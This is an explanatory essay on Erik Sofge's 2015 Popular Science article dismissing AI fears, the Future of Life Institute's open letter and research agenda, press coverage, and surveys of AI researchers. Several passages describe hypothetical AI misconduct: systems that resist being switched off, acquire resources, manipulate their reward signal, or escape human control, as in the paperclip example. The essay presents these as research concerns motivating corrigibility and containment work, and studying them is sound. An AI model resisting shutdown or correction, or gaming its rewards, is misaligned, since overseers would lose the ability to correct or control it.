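# Erik Sofge's 2015 Popular Science article against the fear of artificial intelligence

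## What was Sofge responding to?

Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) is an article by the journalist Erik Sofge about how the press covers artificial intelligence (AI). It appeared in mid-January 2015, a few days after a young non-profit, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), released an open letter on AI research. Several news outlets presented that letter as a warning of catastrophe. Sofge read it as mild and hopeful, and accused reporters of lying about it. He also argued that few AI researchers fear a machine takeover, and that there are technical reasons to doubt one could happen. By the evening of 15 January the article had reached the discussion site Slashdot. In a post there titled *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing AI*, Sofge, under the username malachiorion (2015), accused tech reporters of getting the story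 wrong "on purpose".

A few terms are central to the dispute. Human-level AI, which researchers also call artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a system that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Nobody had built one in 2015. Programs could beat people at chess or rank search results, but each was useless outside its own task. A superintelligence is a system that greatly surpasses people in nearly all cognitive tasks. An intelligence explosion is rapid, sustained self-improvement by an AI system, which Sofge calls "bootstrapping". An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. A person can expect human-level AI and still doubt that an intelligence explosion would follow, so "worrying about AI" covers several different opinions.

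### The warnings of 2014

On 1 May 2014 The Independent ran an opinion piece on the subject by the physicist Stephen Hawking, tied to the release of the film *Transcendence*. The headline opened with his name, though he had three co-authors. One was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook. The others were the physicists Max Tegmark, a founder of FLI, and Frank Wilczek, a Nobel laureate.

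Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) wrote that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last, "unless we learn how to avoid the risks". They argued that no physical law stops anyone from arranging matter so that it computes better than a brain does, and that machines with superhuman intelligence could then repeatedly improve their own design, as the mathematician Irving Good had suggested in 1965. Mostly they complained that little serious research on AI's risks was going on outside a handful of non-profits, including FLI, whereas people would prepare if aliens sent word that they would arrive in a few decades.

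Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, set out the worry at length in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). His argument relies heavily on two theses, which Brundage (2015) explains clearly in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of the book. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, because intelligence here just means skill at achieving goals. An agent as clever as Einstein could, without contradiction, want only to count blades of grass. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals would still want many of the same means, such as staying in existence, keeping their goals unchanged, thinking better and acquiring resources. A very capable system with a badly chosen goal would therefore have reasons to resist being switched off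 and to take things that people need, even if it did not hate anyone.

In *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, Bostrom (2014) described a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It might eliminate people because they could switch it off, which would mean fewer paperclips, and because it could use the atoms in their bodies.

How dangerous this is depends partly on speed. Bostrom treats the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as the effort that goes into improving it ("optimization power") divided by the difficulty of improving it ("recalcitrance"). At first human engineers supply the effort. Past a crossover point the system supplies most of it, so effort rises with intelligence. If difficulty then stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If difficulty rises in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows only linearly. The outcome therefore depends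 heavily on the difficulty of improvement, which nobody knew how to measure, and Brundage, who admired the book, reported doubts on this point. The economist Robin Hanson saw intelligence as a collection of many separate abilities with "no one place to improve it", and so could not see how one project would outrun the rest of the world. The researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that more funding for a technology reliably makes it advance faster.

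Bostrom cited a survey of AI experts whose median answer put a 50% probability on human-level machine intelligence by mid-century, and added that it could come much sooner or much later. He did not say that any of this was close, and Brundage thought that many would-be debunkers missed this. They pointed to the limits of current AI, when the claim was that making such systems safe might be hard enough to justify starting decades ahead. Bostrom was also critical of *The Terminator*, saying that films favour stories with human heroes and beatable machines. He considered the question of whether to stop building AI "somewhat idle", since nobody was going to stop.

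Most people met the idea in a much shorter form. On 3 August 2014, Elon Musk, the head of the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In another tweet, he hoped that humans were not just the "biological boot loader for digital superintelligence" (a boot loader is the small program that starts a computer's main software). Pasick (2014) reproduced both tweets in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*.

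On 24 October an audience member at an MIT symposium asked Musk about AI, and he guessed that it was probably "our biggest existential threat" (Live Science, *Elon Musk*, 2014). *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'* (Kedmey, 2014) takes the phrase in its headline from the same event. *Perils of Artificial Intelligence* (Shanks, 2015) quotes a more sober remark, in which Musk said he was increasingly inclined to want some regulatory oversight, perhaps at the national and international level.

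Hawking returned to the theme on 2 December, when the BBC asked him about the new software he used to communicate. "The development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race," he answered, as quoted in the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*. He expected such a system to redesign itself ever faster while slow biological evolution held people back. For an opposing view, the BBC quoted Rollo Carpenter, creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who believed people would stay in charge of the technology "for a decently long time". AFP's *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014) likened the scenario to the *Terminator* films.

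By the end of 2014, newspaper readers had seen memorable lines from two famous men, neither of whom worked in AI, but much less of the argument behind those lines. Sofge's irritation at their repetition is easy to understand, though he was also slow to look for the argument himself.

### Sofge and the myths of robotics

Robohub's *Finally somebody debunks the Pew Research Center’s “AI, Robotics, and the Future* (August 2014) described Sofge as a Boston-based reporter for Popular Science. *The Singularity* (Payne, 2014) shared a post from Zero Moment, the blog he wrote for the magazine. In May and June 2014, Sofge ran a series on the blog about "the major myths of robotics" and science fiction's role in creating them.

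The series began after Sofge asked whether a self-driving car should sacrifice its owner to save two strangers, and many readers dismissed the question. Some said that robots should just obey Isaac Asimov's fictional law against harming humans, others that robotic cars would never crash. In Popular Science's *Robots Are Strong*, he concluded that people do not understand how robots work because novelists invented the robot long before engineers could build one. Real robots do one or two things competently and everything else terribly. He also accused journalists there of exaggerating what machines could do when they should have been correcting the fiction, about eight months before FLI published its letter. In the next post, Popular Science's *The End Is A.I*, he dismissed the singularity, a future transformed beyond prediction by superhuman machines, as a matter of faith.

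Popular Science's *Robots Are Evil* criticized a newspaper piece that Hawking had co-written. Sofge wrote that Hawking was afraid of robots "because they might turn evil", and that a Johnny Depp film had prompted the fear. He traced the evil robot from Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, a satire about class in which artificial workers rise up and kill their makers, to Skynet, the military computer in *The Terminator*. This is good literary history but a weak answer to the newspaper piece. Sofge credited the piece to Hawking alone and called him a Nobel winner, though the laureate was Hawking's co-author Wilczek. He also left out Russell, so a reader would not learn that a leading AI researcher had signed the same warning.

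The four authors had asked whether anyone could control AI in the long run. They, too, had said nothing about machines turning evil. Sofge did notice, in *R.U.R.*, a version of the story in which machines destroy humanity through "blind momentum and numbers" with no ill will. That version is close to the one Bostrom defends, but Sofge treated it as the evil-robot myth in disguise and moved on.

### The conference in San Juan

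FLI was less than a year old. According to the NZ Herald, 33 people met at Tegmark's home in 2014 to discuss existential threats from technology and decided to start an institute. Shanks dates the founding to March of that year and describes FLI as run by volunteers, with well-known advisers including the actors Morgan Freeman and Alan Alda as well as Russell and Bostrom. Musk and Hawking were also advisers.

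FLI held its first conference, *The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges*, from 2 to 5 January 2015 at a hotel in San Juan, Puerto Rico. Sofge put the attendance at roughly 70 researchers and called the event "genuinely secretive". FLI had told no reporters about it beforehand, and its organisers would not give him a full list of attendees afterwards. FLI said it wanted participants to speak candidly, so it admitted no press and applied what it called Chatham House Rules, under which nobody would share a participant's talk or statements without permission. FLI later published the programme, many of the slides and a group photograph with names in *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015).

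The programme had four themes: the economic effects of AI, the creation of human-level AI, the intelligence explosion, and law and ethics. The second and third concerned machines at or beyond the human level, and the other two dealt with nearer-term questions. The organisers of the law session observed that if self-driving cars halved the 32,000 annual road deaths in the United States, their makers would face 16,000 lawsuits over the remaining deaths and get no thanks for the lives saved.

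The session most relevant to Sofge's article was "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", held on the Sunday afternoon. The speakers were Bostrom, Musk, the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn, who helped to pay for the conference, and Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell who also sat on the scientific organising committee. Selman debated the matter there alongside the people Sofge considered alarmists, and he became Sofge's main source for the view that superintelligence is not much of a worry.

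### The letter and its signatories

The Future of Life Institute had published its letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), by 12 January, when the first press reports about it appeared. The page that now holds the text is dated 28 October 2015, months after the letter came out. The letter has four paragraphs.

The letter's signatories began by describing the state of the field. For about 20 years, researchers had concentrated on intelligent agents, systems that perceive and act in some environment, and had defined intelligence roughly as the ability to make good decisions, plans or inferences. Shared theory and more data and processing power had brought successes in speech recognition, image classification, machine translation and other tasks.

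In the next paragraph, the signatories write that once such abilities have commercial value, even small improvements repay large investments in further research. They see a broad consensus that AI research is progressing steadily. They call the potential benefits huge, suggest that the end of disease and poverty is "not unfathomable", and conclude that people should study how to reap the benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls".

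In the third paragraph, the signatories recommend that researchers work on making AI beneficial as well as more capable, and say that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They cite as a precedent a 2008–09 panel on long-term AI futures, which Selman had co-chaired for the field's main professional association, and refer readers to an attached document of research topics in computer science, law, economics and philosophy. They end by calling this research important, timely and possible to begin now.

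The letter contains nothing darker than those two quoted phrases. Sofge called it "a pretty bloodless affair", and he was right about the wording. But its passage on benefits repeats the Independent piece almost word for word, including the remark that "everything that civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence". Sofge had mocked that piece seven months before he praised the letter. The letter omits war from the list of evils that AI might end, and it has the phrase about pitfalls where Hawking and his co-authors said that creating AI might be the last event in human history. Tegmark co-wrote the newspaper piece and was the contact for the letter, though it is unclear who did the redrafting.

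Shanks counted more than 5,000 signatories by 22 January, over 50 of them from Google, and FLI's counter later passed 11,000. Musk, Hawking and Bostrom all signed. So did five people Sofge would quote as sceptics: Selman; Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory; Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal; and Dileep George and Scott Phoenix, the founders of the AI company Vicarious. Selman, George and Phoenix had also been in San Juan, but LeCun and Bengio are not in the list of participants in FLI's *The Future of AI* (2015). People who disagreed sharply about superintelligence could all sign the letter, because it committed them only to the view that research on safe and useful AI is worth doing. A signature is therefore poor evidence of whether someone feared an intelligence explosion.

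Sofge wrote his article within days, after speaking to Selman and to Viktoriya Krakovna, a Harvard doctoral student and co-founder of FLI. His examples of bad coverage were stories by the BBC and the technology site CNET, and he called Musk and Hawking "the collective voice of AI panic". In the surviving text, which has lost its block quotations, he doesn't mention that both men had signed the letter and advised the institute behind it, or that Musk had spoken at its conference. He attacks the best-known quotations about superintelligence but doesn't name Bostrom or address his book, which Musk had told people to read.

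Sofge amended the article almost immediately, after Musk announced a $10 million donation for research on keeping AI beneficial, with FLI to distribute the grants. In an added note, Sofge conceded that he had either "underplayed FLI's interest in taking immediate action related to superintelligence" or underestimated how panicked Musk was.

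## Did the press misrepresent the letter?

Sofge objected to how reporters work as well as to what they printed. His Popular Science article describes how he thinks a frightening AI story gets written. The journalist reads a document online and interviews nobody who helped to write it. For context, the journalist pastes in old remarks by Musk and Hawking, who are "talking about a subject that is neither of their specialties". The headline then conjures up "skeletal androids stomping human skulls underfoot". Sofge says more reporting would spoil the story, because experts tend to point out that "the theater isn't on fire". He concluded from the coverage of the FLI letter that many journalists are not just missing the point about AI but "are lying to you".

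Sofge did call Selman, who told him that the letter was meant to calm the hysteria in the press and to raise nearer-term problems, such as a mortgage company's software breaking privacy law by digging too deep into an applicant's data. Selman said the popular press always goes for superintelligence and AI taking over, which is "not that big of a worry for us". He did want research to make sure that systems with high-level goals don't reach them in ways nobody anticipated. That is a milder version of Bostrom's worry, since the paperclip machine also reaches its goal in a way its makers never intended. Selman and Bostrom differed mainly over how capable such a system might become.

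Krakovna was alarmed that reporters had written almost exclusively about superintelligence. FLI had wanted to show that AI researchers are "a community of responsible people" trying to build beneficial machines. Her account and Selman's are good evidence of what the organisers hoped the letter would do, but weaker evidence of what FLI had published, because Krakovna and Selman both had an interest in the letter being received calmly.

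### The BBC and CNET stories

The BBC News headline "Experts pledge to rein in AI research" is false. The signatories pledged nothing, and they wrote "We recommend expanded research", which is close to the opposite of reining it in.

The story under the headline is much better. It repeats the imaginary pledge, but describes it as a pledge to ensure that AI research benefits mankind. It fairly summarises the letter's points about progress, benefits and pitfalls, and mentions two topics for study: the economic effects of AI on jobs, and restraints on AI systems that run infrastructure, in case those systems break down. But the BBC quoted nobody who had worked on the letter, and ended the story with Hawking's warnings from December, under the subheading "Rampant AI". The story follows Sofge's recipe almost step for step.

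CNET's story is more lurid. Statt (2015), in *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*, opened with a "sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind" and said that experts were preparing for the day "when -- not if" machines become smarter than people. The signatories had not made that prediction, and they had not promised to coordinate progress so that AI stays within human control, as Statt reported they had. But Statt began by saying that "we're decades away" from building such a supercomputer, and he quoted the letter accurately and mentioned the research document.

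The blog post *And just how do you stop every government or scientist* (2015) quotes a longer extract from the CNET story. In it, Statt turns to warnings about "super-intelligent machines" and gives the example of a self-driving car that must weigh the lives of cyclists against those of its passengers. He then mentions a United Nations representative's call for a moratorium on autonomous weapons. Neither problem requires a superintelligence, or even a very clever machine. Statt seems to have been in a hurry and run several subjects together.

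Sofge's evidence supports a charge of haste and distortion, but not of lying, which means asserting something one believes to be false in order to deceive. He shows that one headline was false, that another was sensational, and that neither outlet quoted anyone who had helped to draft the letter or the research document. He shows nothing about what the journalists believed, and he reports no conversation with either newsroom, though his main complaint about them was that they failed to interview people. He calls the lack of interviews "a function of speed" and a tactical decision "whether conscious or not", but an unconscious decision can't be a lie. On Slashdot he dropped that qualification and wrote that reporters were getting the story wrong on purpose.

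Two stories are also a small sample, and other outlets covered the same news better. AFP's *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015) has a sober headline and mentions possible loss of control of AI as one research concern alongside weapons and liability for driverless cars. The Register's *Hawking and friends* (2015) has a joke about enslavement under its headline, but it reports that the letter's tone was "considerably more upbeat" than the "Cassandra-like warnings" of Hawking and Musk. Sofge made the same point a few days later. Gizmodo's *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks*, whose writer had signed the letter, states that the signatories were not calling for a ban on AI research.

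FLI did not publicly complain. In *January 2015 Newsletter*, Galef (2015) listed Popular Science, the BBC and CNET among the outlets that had featured the letter, without mentioning that Popular Science had accused the other two of lying.

### The research document

Sofge called the research document "remarkably even-handed". He acknowledged its section on fears of superintelligence but said little about what was in it. The Future of Life Institute was still revising the document on 23 January, about a week after he wrote. Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey, a researcher at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, published it in AI Magazine later in 2015. The details that follow come from that published version, so Sofge may have read somewhat different wording.

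The Future of Life Institute document has a short-term half and a long-term half. The short-term half covers the economy (which jobs will machines take, and in what order?), law and ethics (who pays when a driverless car kills someone, and can anyone define an autonomous weapon precisely enough to ban it?), and computer science. Russell and his co-authors divide the computer science into four problems:

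- Verification means proving that a system has certain formal properties: "Did I build the system right?"
- Validity means making sure that a system which meets its formal requirements doesn't also do something unwanted: "Did I build the right system?"
- Security means preventing outsiders from manipulating the system.
- Control means keeping the ability to correct a system once it is running: "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?"

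They explain the gap between verification and validity using the form of a proof about a system, "if the environment satisfies assumption φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirement ψ". Even if the proof is correct, the system can be harmful because φ is false in the real world or because ψ was the wrong requirement. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, when its designers should have asked for a clean floor. If the robot can empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again.

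The long-term half covers the same four problems in systems that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks. Verification is difficult for a system that rewrites itself, perhaps many times in succession. The system would need to confirm that each new version is sound, but Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that a sufficiently powerful formal system can't do this in the obvious way for another much like itself. Validity is a problem because a capable system that learns from rewards might manipulate the reward signal instead of doing the task. For security, Russell and his co-authors suggest research on "containers" for systems whose behaviour nobody can yet trust.

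The section on control comes closest to the headlines. It cites Bostrom and restates his instrumental convergence thesis in the language of a research proposal: a system pursuing a task would "rationally avoid" deactivation and have reason to acquire resources. Russell and his co-authors recommend work on "corrigible" systems, which don't resist correction or shutdown, and call this work "tractable and useful".

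Russell and his co-authors then discuss the intelligence explosion. They report that the 2008–09 panel felt "overall skepticism" about the prospect but still wanted more research to define it. They also quote Stanford's One Hundred Year Study of Artificial Intelligence, a long-running project on AI's effects, on the concern that people could "lose control of AI systems via the rise of superintelligences" and that such systems "would threaten humanity". The Stanford passage continues with questions about whether such outcomes are possible and how they might arise. In their conclusion, Russell and his co-authors "vigorously contest" the description of their agenda as "anti-AI".

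Sofge therefore had a point when he wrote that FLI was raising runaway AI as a question and not announcing a threat. But he also wrote that FLI wanted the question explored "though not with any particular urgency", when the signatories had called the research timely and ready to start. He argued that until someone shows that this apocalypse is feasible in principle, "there's nothing to safeguard against". The document recommends safeguards without first requiring such a demonstration. Someone who had read only Sofge's article would have been surprised to find FLI proposing work on machines that avoid being switched off. So would someone who had read only the BBC's story, which understated the long-term problem by describing it as limiting the damage from a breakdown.

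### Musk's gift and FLI's later letters

Musk announced his donation on 15 January and presented it as support for the scientists. *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) quotes him as saying, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." He added that he agreed with them. Musk was gloomier in a video that Sofge quoted in part in his update: "You can construct scenarios where recovery of human civilization does not occur."

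Sofge quickly and fairly candidly admitted that he might have underplayed FLI's interest in superintelligence, though he left the body of the article unchanged. He also predicted that journalists would seize on Musk's words, and he was right. The same day, Engadget's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI from going full Skynet* (2015) described the money as help to "prevent an AI takeover".

The programme itself expanded AI research, as the letter had recommended, rather than restricting it. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (CSER, 2015) reported that most of the money would go to technical AI research and the rest to related work in economics, law, ethics and policy. FLI opened applications on 22 January and planned to award about $6 million in the first round. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, recommended another $1,186,000 for the proposals.

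FLI's later letters were different. In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4, FLI called on all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months, but the laboratories carried on. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including Musk, Russell, Bengio and Selman, who had told Sofge eight years earlier that superintelligence was not much of a worry. Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of the AI industry, and others objected that the letter was sensationalist and amplified a science-fiction scenario at the expense of current problems. Sofge had made much the same criticism of the press in 2015.

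In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The call has 134,015 signatures, according to its page. "Experts call for AI research to be reined in" would have been a reasonable headline in 2023, and "to protect mankind from machines" a reasonable summary of the aim in 2025. These later developments don't make the 2015 headlines accurate, since those were about a different letter, but they do make it harder to treat superintelligence as a side interest FLI included out of politeness, which is roughly how Sofge presented it.

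### Studies of AI coverage

Sofge also generalised, writing that comparing AI journalism to a carnival sideshow gave "most AI coverage" too much credit. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016), which analysed 30 years of New York Times articles, is the best check on that claim for the period he was writing about. It found that discussion of AI had risen sharply since 2009 and had been consistently more optimistic than pessimistic. Worries about losing control of AI had grown in recent years, but so had hopes for its use in healthcare and education. At this one broadsheet, at least, Sofge had mistaken a real rise in worry for the general tone.

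Newer studies cover more outlets. For *The Many Morals of AI* (2026), Piper and Pearman collected 12,924 articles published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Roughly 9,000 were mainly about AI. The rest, which turned up in the same searches but were about something else, served as a comparison. They used two language models to label each article's tone and the moral of its story. After adjusting for differences between models and prompts, they estimated that a North American article about AI had a 33.1% chance of being negative, compared with 12.8% to 14.7% in the other regions.

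The comparison articles weaken that apparent support for Sofge. In North America they had a 40.8% chance of being negative, so journalists there wrote more negatively about other subjects than about AI. North American AI stories were also 15.1 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral, but the gap shrank to 5.0 points once Piper and Pearman accounted for tone. Most of the negativity seems typical of North American news in general. However, the labels depend on language models, and the two models agreed only moderately on the most common morals.

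Headlines may be a little more negative than articles. *The guarded engagement loop*, a paper on why people hold back from using AI, summarises a large international study in which most AI headlines were neutral, but more were negative than positive.

Tone is also a crude measure of alarmism, since a story about biased hiring software can be negative without being apocalyptic. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examines which risks reporters write about. The researchers gathered 31,252 articles published from January 2022 to October 2024 by 115 news sites in six countries, and used a language model to sort the harms into standard categories. The most common category overall was socioeconomic and environmental risks, which includes job losses and inequality, though right-leaning American outlets wrote most about malicious use. The researchers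 could retrieve only 17.5% of the articles they had identified, partly because of paywalls, so the sample leans towards free news. Even so, machine takeover was not the press's main theme in those years.

A common fear about alarming coverage of AI is that talk of extinction distracts people from problems that already exist. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. All then rated what AI might do.

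Headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. The effect was small, at 0.28 points on a five-point scale in one experiment and 0.25 in another. On a ten-point scale it was 0.31 points, and no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Concern about immediate harms did not consistently drop. In one experiment, ratings of how serious those harms would be fell by 0.42 points out of ten, but this was just short of significance after correction, and the next experiment did not reproduce it. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

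This is decent evidence against the distraction theory, but it is less directly relevant to Sofge's complaint. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing uniform, which removed the luridness he objected to. Reading five headlines in one sitting is also very different from seeing *Terminator* references for years.

Sofge ended his article by claiming that "nothing grabs readers like threatening their lives". Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who study how to get the public involved in AI policy, give some reason to doubt this. They argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to grasp. Concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. However, people may click on a story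 about killer robots without acting on it, and a website that earns its money from clicks would still benefit.

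## Were AI researchers really unworried?

Sofge granted that some AI researchers were "extremely concerned" about superintelligence, but in his January article he put them "in the extreme minority". He was right that Musk and Hawking worked in other fields, but this matters less than he thought, because Russell had signed the same warning as Hawking. It is harder to tell how common the worry was within the field. In January Sofge had little evidence except Selman's word, and he published more two weeks later, when Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates also expressed concern.

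### Sofge's four interviews

On 28 January 2015 a Reddit user asked Gates how much of a threat machine superintelligence would be. Gates said he was "in the camp that is concerned", VentureBeat reported. He expected machines to take over many jobs first, which would be good if people managed it well. A few decades later, he thought, machines would be intelligent enough to be a concern. He agreed with Musk and didn't understand why some people were unconcerned.

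Sofge answered within days in Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015). He printed long replies from George and Phoenix of Vicarious, LeCun of Facebook and Bengio of Montréal. He had contacted all four for a print feature, choosing them, he said, for their work in machine learning, not their published opinions. One told him that superintelligence would not arrive "suddenly or by accident", and another that researchers were far from building even the intelligence of a mouse. Sofge reported that Vicarious was doing nothing about superintelligence, although Musk had invested in the company to keep an eye on AI. He concluded that "genuine A.I. researchers" don't worry about superintelligence sneaking up on them, "now or in the future".

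Popular Science's print feature, *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*, ran in the March 2015 issue. In it, George said the field was a long way from building anything that should concern the public. Bengio was worried about the fear-mongering itself, which he said might put off students and investors, or lead "crazy people" who believed the warnings to attack researchers. Sofge concluded that the field's most urgent problem was branding.

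The interviews are good evidence that several eminent researchers did not expect superintelligence soon. But four people, two of them from the same company, are too few to show how many of their colleagues agreed, so the interviews can't support the phrase "extreme minority." Sofge's rule of choosing interviewees by research record was sensible, but it could equally have led him to Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, who had been warning about superintelligence for years. Sofge also noticed that the common thread in the replies was timing, and researchers who think a danger is far off may still think it is large.

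### Alexander's counter-list

In May 2015 the blogger Scott Alexander quoted Sofge's conclusion, along with similar passages from two other articles, in his Slate Star Codex post *AI Researchers On AI Risk*. He complained that such articles relied on a few "cherry-picked" sceptics, and he listed ten living researchers who were concerned about AI risk, plus the computing pioneers Alan Turing and Irving Good.

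Russell compared controlling AI to containing nuclear fusion, which fusion researchers treat as a central part of their job. Legg expected human-level AI in the mid-2020s and thought the risks would start to matter in practice after that. Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning (training a system through rewards), said at FLI's conference in San Juan that future AI systems "will not be under our control".

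Alexander's list was as selective as Sofge's, but he was open about including only people who had made strong statements. He counted statements about an early singularity as well as statements about danger, so the roboticist Hans Moravec qualifies even though he looks forward to robots as humanity's heirs. The list shows that some serious researchers were worried, but even an extreme minority could easily supply ten names. One sensible comment, published on Econlib, was that economists could draw up similar rival lists about the minimum wage, and that the most likely explanation is that nobody knows enough to settle the matter.

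Alexander did not think the lists were the main point either. He agreed with the sceptics that human-level AI was nowhere near and that banning AI research would be idiotic. He found that both camps wanted a few bright people to start preliminary work. Selman had told Sofge much the same in January, calling the problem a job for "a few people".

LeCun went further, saying that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very distant, people still needed to "design precautionary measures, and establish guidelines", as bioethics panels had done before genetic engineering became common. Alexander quotes this without giving a source, but it almost certainly comes from LeCun's replies to Sofge, because it refers to Bengio's answer in the way Sofge describes. If so, Sofge's best-known sceptic recommended precautions in the article that presented superintelligence as a low priority.

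The remaining disagreement was about how quickly AI would improve. If AI systems improve gradually, people can deal with problems as they appear. If a system improves suddenly, which Alexander called a "hard takeoff", people need to have worked on the problems beforehand. Alexander doubted that most researchers with opinions on the subject had understood this possibility.

Krakovna, whom Sofge had quoted in January to criticize the press, recommended Alexander's article two days after it appeared. In *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, Krakovna (2015) summed up the agreement as "hype is bad and research into potential risks is good". Her endorsement is not entirely independent, since Alexander had thanked people at FLI for helping with the post. In the comments, Alexander answered the argument about credentials by writing that anyone who dismisses worried AI researchers as biased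 and worried outsiders as ignorant has "ruled out ever trusting anyone".

### Surveys of researchers

A claim about proportions is best tested with a survey, and Sofge could have consulted one. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gives the full results of the poll that Bostrom had cited in his book. A short version had been in print since 2014. The paper also describes a much older poll of 67 British and American computer scientists, which the AI researcher Donald Michie published in 1973. About half of those who answered a question about machines taking over human affairs considered the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

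Müller and Bostrom sent their own poll to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013, and 170 replied. They asked when there would be a 50% chance of a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They also asked respondents to assume such a machine would exist and to divide 100% among five outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

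| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance | Mean probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 18% |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 8% |

People from the AGI conferences, which Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted, supplied over two-fifths of the replies and gave the most alarming answers. The most-cited authors provide a better test of Sofge's claim. On average, they put the probability of existential catastrophe at 8% and that of an outcome that was bad on balance at a further 13%. More than half of them put the combined probability at 15% or higher, according to MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. These answers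 suggest that concern was not limited to an extreme minority, though 29 people is a very small sample. The group shared Sofge's doubts about a sudden explosion, giving a median probability of 5% that superintelligence would follow within two years of human-level machines.

The MIT Technology Review article was a reply to the AI researcher Oren Etzioni, who had used his own survey to argue that few experts see AI as a threat. But Etzioni had not asked respondents whether AI was a threat. Writers on both sides often make the mistake of treating a late predicted date for advanced AI as if it meant a low risk.

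A larger survey followed in 2016. Katja Grace and her colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had presented work at major AI conferences, and 352 replied. Alexander, who disclosed that Grace was his girlfriend, discussed the results on Slate Star Codex. On average, respondents gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2062. When asked about every occupation instead, they put the 50% date at 2139. The two questions should mean nearly the same thing, so the researchers can't have had firm views about timing.

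About 70% of respondents thought Russell's argument, that a highly capable system might pursue goals its makers didn't intend, pointed to at least a moderately important problem. But only 5% placed it among the most important problems in the field, and 63% considered work on it less valuable at that time than work on other problems. When Grace's team asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, 47% said more than it did then and 11% said less.

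Sofge called superintelligence a "low-priority research topic" among researchers, and in this survey a year later, most of them did rank it low. But he was wrong to infer that they saw no real problem.

Later surveys also show that researchers can change when they expect AI advances without changing how much danger they expect. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey of 296 machine-learning researchers. They expected an AI-written New York Times bestseller by 2034, compared with 2059 in the 2016 survey, but they were optimistic about AI's effects on humanity.

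The best-known survey is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which Grace's team ran in 2023. They wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 replied. In one question, they asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who received this version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) repeats these figures. The mean is much higher because some respondents gave very high probabilities. Two other versions of the question produced medians of 5% or 10%.

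Only 15% of those contacted replied, so the result could reflect who chose to answer. Grace addresses this in the *FAQ* of AI Impacts, the group she leads. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 95% of the people who answered at least one question reached the end. Respondents who had hardly thought about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. These checks make it unlikely that the figure came mainly from people already very worried about AI. A comparable survey in 2025 had an even lower response rate, 4%.

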